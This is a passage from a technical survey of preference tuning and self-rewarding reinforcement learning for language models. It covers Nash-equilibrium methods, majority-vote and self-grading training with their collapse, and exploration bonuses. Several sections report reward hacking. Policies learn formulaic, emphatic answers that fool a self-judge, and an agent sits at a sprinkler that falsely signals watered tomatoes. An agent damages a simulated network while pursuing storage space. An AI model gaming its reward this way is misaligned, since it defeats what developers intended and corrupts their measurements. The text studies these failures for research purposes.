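p(i) ∝ q(i) × exp(β w(i)/(1 − α)).

This is the Nash policy for a game with KL coefficient (1 − α)/β. Settings with the same value of β/(1 − α) therefore share a resting point, but they don't all reach it. In the cycle with a = 0.3, for example, that value is 10 both for α = 0 with β = 10 and for α = 0.9 with β = 1. Each round multiplies the squared distance from the resting point by 3 in the first setting, so the policy circles, and by 0.84 in the second, so it settles. Many small steps reach a point that large ones overshoot, but each step needs new comparisons.

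Another approach is to let the policy circle and average the results. In the three-answer cycle, a mixture of policies from different points on the circle can give the answers nearly equal probability even when no single policy does. The algorithm in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) does this by returning a policy chosen at random from all its rounds. For large language models, that means storing every version and being ready to run any of them, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes as prohibitive. Much of the later work is therefore on methods whose last policy converges. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a simple self-play method is equivalent to a form of IPO on fresh data, identifies a possible instability in the method, and adds a stabilising step. *Magnetic Preference Optimization*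 (2024) proves that its method's last policy reaches the equilibrium of the original game, rather than one shifted by a KL penalty.

The benefit over ordinary methods is smaller when a Condorcet winner exists. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) argues that, under realistic assumptions about the data, ordinary training with a reward model already finds that winner. The election figures suggest that such a winner usually exists, at least for people's preferences.

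Nash methods also don't prevent narrowing. When judges prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, the Nash policy without a KL penalty writes A every time, because any policy that sometimes wrote B would lose to it. Keeping both answers requires an objective that rewards variety directly. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) does this through the data, by choosing training pairs for diversity as well as quality.

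## Language models that reward their own answers

Preference tuning needs someone to choose between the policy's answers, but some developers have a language model reward itself instead, either by taking a vote among its own answers or by grading them. For the first few hundred steps in several experiments, this worked about as well as training on correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the self-generated reward kept rising.

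### The tipping point of a majority vote

Majority-vote training, such as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), has a model attempt the same question several times and rewards the attempts that reach the most common answer. A program has to check whether two answers match, so the method suits maths problems better than essays.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that the right answer wins the vote. With an odd number of attempts n, it is

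Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n.

If the model is right 40% of the time, the right answer wins a vote of nine attempts only 27% of the time, compared with 73% if the model is right 60% of the time. With 65 attempts, these figures become about 5% and 95%, because a larger vote more reliably picks the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right.

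The rewards then reinforce whichever answer the policy already gives more often. When the model is right 40% of the time, a right answer earns the reward only if at least four of the other eight attempts are also right, which happens 41% of the time. A wrong answer earns it 83% of the time. Training therefore makes the right answer rarer, which further lowers its chance of winning the next vote. When the model is right 60% of the time, the two figures swap and training makes the right answer more common, as it does at any starting rate above 50%.

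With more than two possible answers, the tipping point can differ from 50%. A right answer that the model gives 35% of the time usually wins if the wrong answers are scattered, but one that it gives 45% of the time usually loses to a single wrong answer that it gives 50% of the time. Hwang and Hwang prove a matching result for the variant that rewards agreement with a second sample. With too little exploration, training almost always ends on whichever answer was most common at the start.

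### Sharpening

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, prove that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's favourite answer, y*, to 1. Only attempts that give y* earn a reward, so a small update with learning rate η raises ln P(y*) by about

η × P(y*) × ‖∇ ln P(y*)‖².

This is never negative, so ln P(y*) keeps rising towards its maximum of 0, where P(y*) is 1. It can't level off below 0 because, in the simplified policy that the proof uses, with a separate parameter for every answer, the gradient disappears only when the probability reaches 1. The policy therefore ends up certain of y*, even if y* is wrong.

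The proof assumes that the same answer wins every vote. In the example with nine attempts, an answer that the policy gives 60% of the time loses about a quarter of the votes. The average update still favours that answer, but when the two answers are almost equally likely, the other could win enough votes in a row by chance to move the policy past the tipping point.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a similar theorem and estimate how quickly the majority answer gains probability. If training after each vote reached the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, measured from the current policy, the odds of the majority answer would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per vote. At β = 1, a wrong answer that starts with a probability of 60% would reach 80%, 92% and 97% after one, two and three votes. Real training takes only one small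 step per vote, so the probability rises more slowly.

Under the theorem, the final policy writes only solutions that lead to the majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before training. He and colleagues call this sharpening, because training strengthens the model's existing preferences without adding new solutions.

Sharpening can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly 70%, 60% and 30% of the time, and each question has only one wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 53%. After sharpening, it always gets the first two right and the third wrong, for an average of 67%. If sharpening were the only effect, accuracy would rise to a plateau and stay there.

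### How long the improvement lasts

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on the majority vote among its own 32 attempts at each question. They tested it on problems from two American competitions, AIME and AMC, that were not in its training data. When trained on MATH, a set of 12,000 competition problems, or on 919 older AIME problems, it reached essentially the same peak accuracy as the same model trained on correct answers.

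The third training set, DAPO, is harder and has 17,398 problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The peak was about 75% of that model's final accuracy. It was still roughly double the original model's accuracy, as with the other two training sets. The MATH run also collapsed when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

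After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. If training only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, we would not expect this. But one network answers all the questions, and it can win every majority vote by giving the same answer to all of them. On hard problems, this may be easier to learn than a consistent answer to each question. It also does much more damage, because the model then gets wrong the questions its majority had answered correctly.

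He et al. looked for settings that would avoid the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five self-generated rewards, the majority vote and four measures of the model's confidence, and tuned four training settings. Nearly every combination eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

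The rewards failed in different ways. With majority voting and one of the confidence measures, performance declined gradually. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. Rewards for low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict, which lowers the average.

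The starting model mattered more than the settings. With majority voting on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. Another 1.5B model, trained beforehand on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout the run. He et al. call collapse inevitable, though this model did not collapse during its run. They also found that models that took longer to collapse gained more from later training on correct answers. They suggest testing models by their time to collapse, which they say takes little compute and no labels. However, they define collapse as fewer than 1% of rewards being accurate, so measuring it requires correct answers.

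Over 600 steps, runs on 32 or 128 training questions stayed stable, while runs on 512 or more collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation from their own runs on small test sets. With only a few questions, the votes soon become unanimous, so every attempt gets the same reward and the policy has nothing left to learn from. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers still differ, so training keeps pushing them towards agreement. In the 600-step runs, He and colleagues also found that training on fewer questions changed the policy less. With 32 questions, its final KL from the starting model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 questions.

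### Steadier votes

Shafayat and colleagues tested the feedback loop fairly directly by having the original model vote once on every question and storing the winning answers as fixed labels. Training was then stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with fresh votes. The stored labels contained all of the original model's majority errors, so the collapse comes from updating the labels as the policy changes, not from wrong labels alone.

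In the Atari experiments, by contrast, freezing the reward made things worse, probably because the reward came from a learned model rather than stored labels. A frozen reward model scores any behaviour, including behaviour absent from its training data, so the policy can search for behaviour that scores higher than it should. A stored label rewards only one answer to one question. If the label is wrong, the policy can learn the wrong answer, but it can't find another answer that earns the reward. The drawback of fixed labels is that they don't improve as the model does.

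Easier questions also helped. To find them without using correct answers, Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the model's attempts agreed most often. The model trained on these questions for three passes without collapsing and reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with correct answers. This fits the tipping point, since the model is more likely to be right about a question when most of its attempts agree.

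*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating the labels but takes them from a different source than the answers they reward. One version rephrases each question and uses the majority answer to the rephrased question to reward answers to the original, and vice versa. A second version takes the majority answer from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the policy's past weights. The teacher changes quickly at first and more slowly later. If, for illustration, each update kept 99% of the old average, the teacher's starting weights would still make up half of it after about 69 steps, so new bad behavior in the policy would go unrewarded for some time.

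The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-8B-Base after training on MATH. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500 is a sample of 500 test problems from MATH.

| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.8 | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Correct answers | 87.3 | 82.6 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 89.8 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
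| Vote on rephrased question | 93.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Vote by slow teacher | 92.4 | 80.8 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 91.0 | 81.4 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

Both versions beat plain voting on three of the four tests, usually by two to four points. They did slightly worse on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. GSM8K, the easiest test, was the only one where they beat training on correct answers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report that training stayed stable where other self-rewarding methods collapsed.

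Neither version rules out the collapse in principle. A model that gives the same answer to every question, rephrased or not, would still earn the full reward. A misconception that survives rephrasing would win both votes. The teacher eventually follows the policy, so it delays a shared mistake but doesn't correct it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that the method prevents collapse, and their runs did stay stable, but they argue only that it makes trivial solutions harder to reach.

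Zhang, Yao and colleagues' method, CoVo, instead bases the reward on whether the steps of a solution already point to its final answer. It measures the probability the model gives each candidate answer after each step. On the MMLU exam, the solution's own answer was the most likely candidate at 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. The gain in accuracy was small. On MATH500, CoVo brought Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to 68.2%, compared with 67.8% with majority voting.

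*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. A limitation of all such safeguards, according to the survey, is that the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers.

### Models that grade their own answers

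Voting does not work for tasks such as writing stories or giving advice, where good answers rarely match, but a model can grade the answers instead. Much of this work builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which the model being trained also judges its own answers to instructions, and its judgements are used as the reward.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model grade its own solutions by answering a single question, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability that the model gave to "Yes" after reading the problem and its solution. Qwen3-4B-Base, trained this way on GSM8K, went from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, and its learning curve closely followed that of a model trained on correct answers.

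When Rentschler and Roberts continued the training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic. Some emphatically presented their answer as the only logical conclusion, and others repeated the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare the judge's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever they read.

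The judge in this run changed along with the policy, but the feedback loop may not have been necessary for the failure. In other runs, Rentschler and Roberts used frozen models as judges, and with two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy also peaked and then declined. A frozen judge cannot adapt to the policy, so that decline is ordinary over-optimisation of a fixed reward. In the shorter runs, results were also similar whether the judge was the current Qwen3 model or a frozen copy of it. A long run against the frozen copy would show how much the loop contributes to the failure.

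Rentschler and Roberts tried adding more judges by averaging the verdicts of the current model and three frozen models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but the same late collapse followed because the policy found formulas that most of the judges accepted.

Self-grading lasted longer on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Checking a solution takes one calculation, which is much easier than searching for one. He and colleagues had small Qwen3 models check their own solutions to 4,000 of these puzzles. Around step 200 the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the checker, but their accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% accuracy to more than 80%. The base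 model of the same size succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so a weak judge can still make the method fail even when checking is easy.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) sustained self-grading for more than 1,000 steps on creative writing. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B. It compares the policy's stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps the program adds a new criterion with half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest, so a trick that satisfies one criterion soon earns less reward.

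On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons. A model trained on absolute scores for a fixed set of criteria won 57.5%. That baseline differs in both the type of score and the use of fixed criteria, so the gap does not separate their effects. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time, which is good evidence that the stories did not improve only by the judge's standards. However, the method is given the criteria, so the policy did not have to learn what makes a story good.

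### Small amounts of labelled data

For a fraction of the training questions, Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer before it gave its verdict. With answers for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable in the long run, where it had collapsed without them. With answers for 1%, or about 75 of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, accuracy fell only slightly.

Answers to 1% of the questions are enough, even though the judge remains easy to fool on the other 99%. One reason is that the policy sees only the question, not whether the judge has an answer to compare with, so it can't learn to fool the judge only on the questions where the judge has none.

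The logarithm in the reward may also reduce the share of questions that need known answers. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the judge gives an honest solution a 90% probability of "Yes" and a persuasive but wrong one 99%. The policy gains ln(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1, by being persuasive. If the judge has the correct answer and its probability of "Yes" drops to 0.1%, the policy loses ln(0.90/0.001), or about 6.8. One exposed solution then cancels the gain from about 70 successful ones, so persuasion no longer raises the average reward once the judge has answers to roughly 1.4% of the questions. Without the logarithm, that share would have to be larger.

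Labels can also help without being part of the reward. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used it to decide when to stop majority-vote training. Accuracy on all their test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small sample from any of them would have been enough to choose a good stopping point. Early stopping keeps the gains made up to that point but leaves the reward as exploitable as before. Putting known answers in the judge's prompt removes some of the extra reward the policy can get by exploiting the judge, so training can continue.

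### Whether selection must come from outside the model

Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survival is the Only Reward* that no system can keep improving on data that it selects by its own standards. A language model learns statistical patterns, and a false answer can fit those patterns perfectly. Adding a second model as a checker does not solve the problem, in their view, because the two models tend to drift into tacit cooperation. They conclude that whatever decides which data to keep must be outside the model, depend on the consequences of the model's actions, and be hard to manipulate.

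Their own system meets these conditions by using storage space as the training signal. An agent writes and runs code on a network of simulated computers, and it later trains only on the attempts that gained it usable space. Three lines of agents learned from this signal, each keeping a different amount of old data. Because all three used the same signal, comparing them can show that outside selection works, but not that a model's own selection would have failed.

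A signal from outside the model can still reward the wrong thing. Storage space is an imperfect goal if people want the computers to keep working, and some runs ended because the agent had damaged the simulated network too badly to continue. The path-finding agents that stepped back and forth were also exploiting a reward from their environment.

The results in which self-training matched labelled training seem to contradict the argument. In the tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.2% on MATH500 both with majority voting and with a standard method that uses correct answers. The smaller Qwen model scored 67.8% with voting and 67.4% with correct answers, and a small Llama model scored 51.0% and 51.8%, respectively.

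But training on correct answers added little in these tests. The larger Qwen model started at 76.4%, so both methods gained less than two points, which left little room for a difference between them.

Larger gains can also come from something other than better reasoning. *Co-rewarding* reports that, before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71% of MATH500 but only 26% of GSM8K, although GSM8K is far easier. The model could surely solve most of the GSM8K problems, so it probably lost marks for another reason, such as the way it presented its answers. Almost any reward that favours a clear final answer might fix that. A jump from about 30% to 90% on GSM8K, with or without labels, is therefore weak evidence that a model's judgement of its own reasoning is as good as an answer key.

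An experiment by He and colleagues supports this doubt. They picked 32 questions on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong and trained the model on its own votes. It became certain of the wrong answers, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose. The votes could not have taught it the right answers. Training may have made the model give its most common answer more consistently, which helps on every question where that answer is right, or taught it to format its answers properly.

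Self-reward can also transfer real knowledge to the policy if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them. To measure this, Motwani and colleagues have the model write N answers and choose the best, then subtract the average quality of a single answer from the quality of the chosen one. If the difference is positive, the policy can improve by learning to write, on the first attempt, the kind of answer it would have chosen. On short fiction, the difference was positive from N = 2 upwards, grew with N, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

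Majority voting is a simple case of the same thing, because the vote is often right when a single attempt is wrong, but its benefit is limited. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model directly on a test's questions, without the answers, the trained model's majority vote was only modestly more accurate than the original model's. Sampling 32 answers from the original model and taking the most common one would already have given most of the benefit.

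Dodgson and colleagues' argument is therefore too strong as a claim about all self-training. A model's judgement contains information about the world from its original training data, and a policy can benefit from that information for more than 1,000 steps, as it did in the fiction experiment. The argument is more convincing as a claim about training that goes on indefinitely. Self-reward relies on the model's existing knowledge without adding to it, and when the votes or grades also change with the policy, training can damage the judgement it depends on.

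## What exploration repairs and what it does not

More exploration would not have helped the models that graded their own answers, because nobody outside the loop was checking what they found. In other loops, the policy seems to have failed because it explored too little. When Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient, the path-finding agents reached about twelve times as many goals in one setting. The benefit depends on the kind of exploration, how the reward model handles new behaviour, and who judges the results.

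### Three ways to explore

Random exploration, such as adding an entropy bonus, spreads the policy's choices without regard to which alternatives are worth trying. Directed exploration seeks out behaviour the reward model is unsure about. Developers often measure this uncertainty by how much several reward models disagree. Optimistic exploration scores each option by the highest reward that still fits the data, then picks the option with the highest score.

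An invented example with three possible answers shows the difference.

| Answer | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| C | −3.0 | −5.0 to −1.0 |

With an entropy bonus of α = 0.5, the best policy writes A 73% of the time, B 27% and C 0.02%. It keeps writing B that often even after hundreds of trials have confirmed that B is worth 0.5. Purely directed exploration picks C because it has the widest range, even though C at its best would be worse than A. Optimistic exploration picks B, because B could be worth as much as 1.5 and A at most 1.1. If B is worth 1.5, the policy has found a better answer, and if B is worth 0.5, its range narrows and the policy goes back to A.

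Early work on learning from preferences, such as Christiano and colleagues (2017), used uncertainty in the reward estimate to choose which queries to put to the judge. Liang and colleagues (2022) added this uncertainty to the policy's reward as a bonus, so that the agent sought out states where the estimate was uncertain. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) tested this bonus on four tasks prone to reward hacking. On three of them, it did worse in early training than their own method, which has no such bonus, and on the fourth it did about as well.

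Seeking uncertainty probably works poorly when most unfamiliar states are bad. For example, when an agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, most treatment plans harm the patient. An agent that seeks uncertainty may therefore learn a lot about harmful plans and little about good ones.

### Waiting for a good answer

Many methods for tuning language models rely on the policy's own randomness to produce new answers. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can be exponentially slow in online DPO. In each round of online DPO, the policy writes two answers, a judge compares them, and DPO refits the policy to all comparisons so far.

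The theorem needs only two possible answers. For any KL coefficient β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which online DPO can fail for the first

½ exp(1/(8β))

rounds. Failing here means that every policy so far is at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of average reward − β × KL. The probability of this failure does not shrink as β does. The formula gives about 6 rounds at β = 0.05, 259 at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

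To see where the exponential comes from, suppose β = 0.02 and the reference writes the better answer once in 518 attempts. If that answer's reward is half a point higher, the best policy multiplies its odds by exp(0.5/0.02), or about 72 billion, and so writes it almost every time. But DPO learns nothing from comparing two copies of the worse answer, so the policy does not change until the better one turns up. In 259 rounds it writes 518 answers, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is the better one. A smaller β lets the best policy move further from the reference, so even rarer answers become worth finding, and halving β squares the 518 attempts to about 268,000.

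All the data in this example is on-policy and the judge compares answers accurately, so fresh labels would not speed things up.

Xie and colleagues' alternative, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. One answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed source, such as the reference. XPO also adds a term to the loss,

c × (sum of ln p over the reference's answers so far),

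where p is the probability that the current policy gives an answer and c sets the strength. Minimising the loss makes these answers less likely, and the probability has to go elsewhere. In the example, the reference nearly always writes the worse answer, so the term shifts probability to the better one before anyone has seen it. If the untried answer turned out to be bad, it would lose its comparisons and the DPO part of the loss would make it rare again.

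The term is a form of optimism because of the way DPO stores rewards. For the best policy under a KL penalty,

β ln(p/q) = r − V,

where q is the reference's probability for the answer, r is its reward, and V is the highest value of the objective that any policy can reach on that prompt. If r and q stay the same, a lower p means a higher V. Making familiar answers less likely therefore amounts to assuming that something better exists elsewhere.

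With XPO, the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best policy grows in proportion to 1/ε² and to coverability, which measures how well a single ideal dataset could cover everything the candidate policies might write. It no longer grows exponentially in 1/β. In the two-answer example, coverability is at most 2 for any β. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as β shrinks. Passive exploration is also slowest when β is small.

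Xie and colleagues note that drawing both answers in a comparison from the current policy can stop XPO from exploring properly, even if the reference policy has good coverage. The AlpacaFarm experiments drew both answers that way.

Xie and colleagues ran a small test of XPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After three rounds, the model scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. They warn that different random seeds can change such scores by 3 to 4 points, so these gains could be noise. Three rounds are also far too few to test an exponential gap.

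Later work has found problems with both the guarantee and the bonuses. XPO's bound still grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, which *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to fix. This growth comes from the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes large reward gaps hard to measure. An answer that is 5 points worse wins 0.7% of comparisons, and one that is 6 points worse wins 0.2%, so it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell the two apart.

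*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) shows that existing bonuses can favour answers the reference already writes often, the opposite of their purpose. One common bonus inflates the estimated rewards to raise V. A small increase in one answer's reward raises V in proportion to the probability that the best policy gives that answer, which is itself proportional to q. If the reference writes A 99% of the time and B 1%, and their estimated rewards are equal, the bonus therefore raises A's reward 99 times as fast as B's. The paper corrects for this by making the bonus depend on the reference, and reports better results than earlier bonuses across several models.

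Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the measured benefits of optimism in language models as modest, even though the gap in theory is large. The theorem describes a worst case that a developer who starts from a good base model may rarely encounter.

### Lowering rewards to stay optimistic

The way a reward model learns from a comparison can also end exploration. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found this while developing preference-based reward repair (PBRR), which learns a correction to a human-written reward function. In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the corrected reward, has a judge compare the policy's trajectories with those of a fixed reference policy, and refits the correction.

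In one task, an agent has to water all the tomatoes on a grid. The written reward is flawed because standing at a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered, so the first policy goes to the sprinkler and stays there. The reference policy waters only three tomatoes, but the judge rightly prefers it to the first policy. With the standard Bradley–Terry loss, the correction raised the rewards along the reference's route. Later policies then overvalued this route and didn't explore the tomatoes on the right-hand side of the grid.

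The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Both corrections satisfy the judge's preference for the reference over the exploit, but only the second gets the policy to try the best behaviour.

| Behaviour | True reward | Written reward | After raising the reference | After lowering the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Reference | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Untried | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

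PBRR encourages the second kind of correction by adding two penalties to the loss. The first applies to changes in either trajectory's reward when the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The second applies when the written reward ranks the pair wrongly, but only to changes in the preferred trajectory's reward, so lowering the other trajectory's reward fixes the ranking without a penalty. Untried behaviour keeps its original score, which is often too high, and the policy tries it until a comparison lowers the score. This keeps the reward optimistic without an uncertainty estimate.

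With simulated labels and three random seeds, PBRR matched or beat every other method on all four tasks by the end of training. Replacing its loss with the standard one lowered performance and made it less stable on all four.

A rival method in the same experiments shows a limit of directed exploration. It also corrected the written reward, but it used the standard loss and had the judge compare the pairs of its own trajectories on which its reward models' predictions differed most. On the tomato grid, those trajectories all headed for the sprinkler, and the judge preferred the ones that passed more tomatoes on the way. The learned reward therefore favoured that part of the grid, and the policy never reached the rest. Choosing the most uncertain pairs did not help, because none of the candidate trajectories contained the useful behaviour.

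PBRR can get stuck as well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the policy already beats the reference but a still better option has a low written reward. The judge's preference agrees with the current ranking, so the loss leaves the reward unchanged. PBRR has an optional step for such cases, which compares the two most different policies that could still be optimal. The researchers left it out of their experiments because finding those policies is intractable with complex rewards. For the version they tested, the theory guarantees only that, if preferences are noise-free, a policy that has stopped changing is at least as good as the reference.

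### Narrowing under a fixed reward

Policies also narrow when the reward is fixed. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, describe this in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several steps. Many paths can lead to the same text, and the reward depends only on whether the finished answer passes an automatic check. A path the policy happens to sample more often receives more positive updates, which makes it more common still. Ahmadi and colleagues call this trajectory locking and present it as an account of what happens in training, not as a theorem.

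Suppose a policy takes one correct path 30% of the time, a second correct path 20% and a wrong path 50%. The policy gradient raises the first path's score by 0.15 and the second's by 0.10 (times the learning rate), although both earn the same reward. If training continues with small steps until 99% of the answers are correct, the first path's share of the correct answers rises from 60% to about 83%.

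The experimental evidence for harm is mixed. A language model judged whether sets of 16 answers to a coding problem used different methods. It rated the original model's answers as more varied than those of a model trained with ESPO, an existing reward-maximising method, on 44% of problems and less varied on 15%. Among correct answers alone, the figures were 34% and 31%, so much of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Ahmadi and colleagues' method, TraFL, trains the policy towards the original model's distribution, reweighted by reward, instead of simply maximising reward. Its correct answers were more varied than the original model's on 31% of problems and less varied on 19%.

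Some loss of variety is unavoidable when a policy improves. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if K possible answers are right, M are wrong, and the policy is right with probability C, its entropy can be at most

−C ln C − (1 − C) ln(1 − C) + C ln K + (1 − C) ln M.

If 2 of 100 possible answers are right, the maximum entropy of the policy's answers falls from about 4.5 nats at 10% accuracy to 1.4 at 90%. If 20 are right, the maximum at 90% accuracy is about 3.5 nats. So a policy can keep more variety on tasks with many good answers, provided it finds them.

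Jiang and colleagues also point out that a common training method stops learning on a question if every sampled answer is wrong, because it learns from differences in reward within a group of answers. To fix this, they let a stronger model influence the next word where the policy is most uncertain. This helps the policy reach correct answers it would rarely find by chance, while the policy still chooses most of the words.

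Lock-in therefore doesn't require a learned reward, but a learned reward makes it harder to escape. If a narrow policy happens to write a good answer under a fixed, accurate check, the answer receives full reward and becomes more common. A learned reward model may score the same answer too low because it was trained on nothing similar, and the policy then becomes less likely to write it again. The answer can help only after the judge has evaluated it and the reward model has learned from that judgement.

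### What exploration costs

Randomness can also introduce bad behavior. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language models to carry out household tasks in a text-based world and to shop on a simulated website. The policies' entropy first fell, then repeatedly surged and subsided. During the surges, the models repeated sentences more often and chose product attributes that did not appear on the page. An attempt with these errors still earned the reward if it succeeded, and the errors often persisted after entropy had fallen. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward collapsed to zero after a surge.

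Li and colleagues trace the surges to the network representing successful and failed attempts too similarly, so that an update that makes a failed attempt less likely also makes successful ones less likely. The policy then spreads its probability more evenly and produces more varied attempts. These interfere with one another less, so training can concentrate on the successful ones until the attempts become too similar again. Adding a loss that trains the network to distinguish successful from failed attempts raised the success rate of the collapsed run from 0% to about 80%.

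Training oscillates here under a fixed reward, so oscillation does not require a learned reward either. The surges arose from ordinary training, and the experiments did not test an exploration bonus. But too strong an entropy bonus could plausibly do similar damage, because a reward for the final result does not penalise bad behaviour in the steps leading to it.

With a learned reward, exploration also gives the policy more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose all answers are equally good and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is overrated by about 1.5 on average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 3.2. Optimistic exploration adds to the risk because it favours answers whose rewards might be too high.

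Finding an error in the reward model through exploration is useful if a judge sees the answer that exposed it and the reward model learns from the correction. Otherwise, the policy trains on the error.

### Which loops more variety would have broken

In the cases discussed so far, more varied behaviour would have helped only if it led to new information about the true reward, or if the reward in use already ranked the new behaviour correctly.

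| Case | Would more varied behaviour have helped? |
|---|---|
| Path-finding agents | Probably. They reached more goals with more exploration, and the environment could rank what they found. |
| Atari agents with early labels only | Not by itself. Nobody was judging the new behaviour. |
| Adversarial imitation | No. The two learners can circle even when exploration is plentiful. |
| Chat models stuck after several rounds | Probably. Restarting from the base policy restored variety, and the judge could score the new answers. |
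| Reward model with a single weight | No. Even with labels on both actions, it ranks them wrongly. |
| Repeated preference tuning | Partly. Data from a fixed source can stop the circling but does not prevent narrowing. |
| Majority voting | It could delay the collapse, but it would not make the vote correct. |

Majority voting shows most clearly why the judge matters, because the vote can favour a wrong answer even when the model often produces the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If it picks one of the two at random on a fifth of its attempts, the right answer rises to 42%, which would still usually lose the vote. More of this randomness cannot raise it above 50%.

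Exploration produces new behaviours, but it breaks a feedback loop only if something outside the loop evaluates those behaviours and the reward model and policy can learn from the evaluations. When Christiano and colleagues adjusted the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration, in their simulated robot experiments, they also kept collecting comparisons so the reward model could learn which of the new behaviours were good.

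### Telling the failures apart

The training reward can't reveal these failures, since it often rises while they happen. Three other measurements can.

A developer needs a measure of task performance that is not used in training, such as goals reached, held-out problems solved, or fresh human judgements. For the path-finding agents, only the number of goals reached showed the problem.

Output variety is harder to measure. Entropy alone is misleading because a model producing nonsense can also have high entropy. For tasks with checkable answers, a useful measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a policy solves more problems on the first attempt but no more within 16 attempts, training has probably concentrated the policy on solutions it could already find. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that pass@k can also rise because the policy gets better at one method,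 so they had a judge compare the methods directly.

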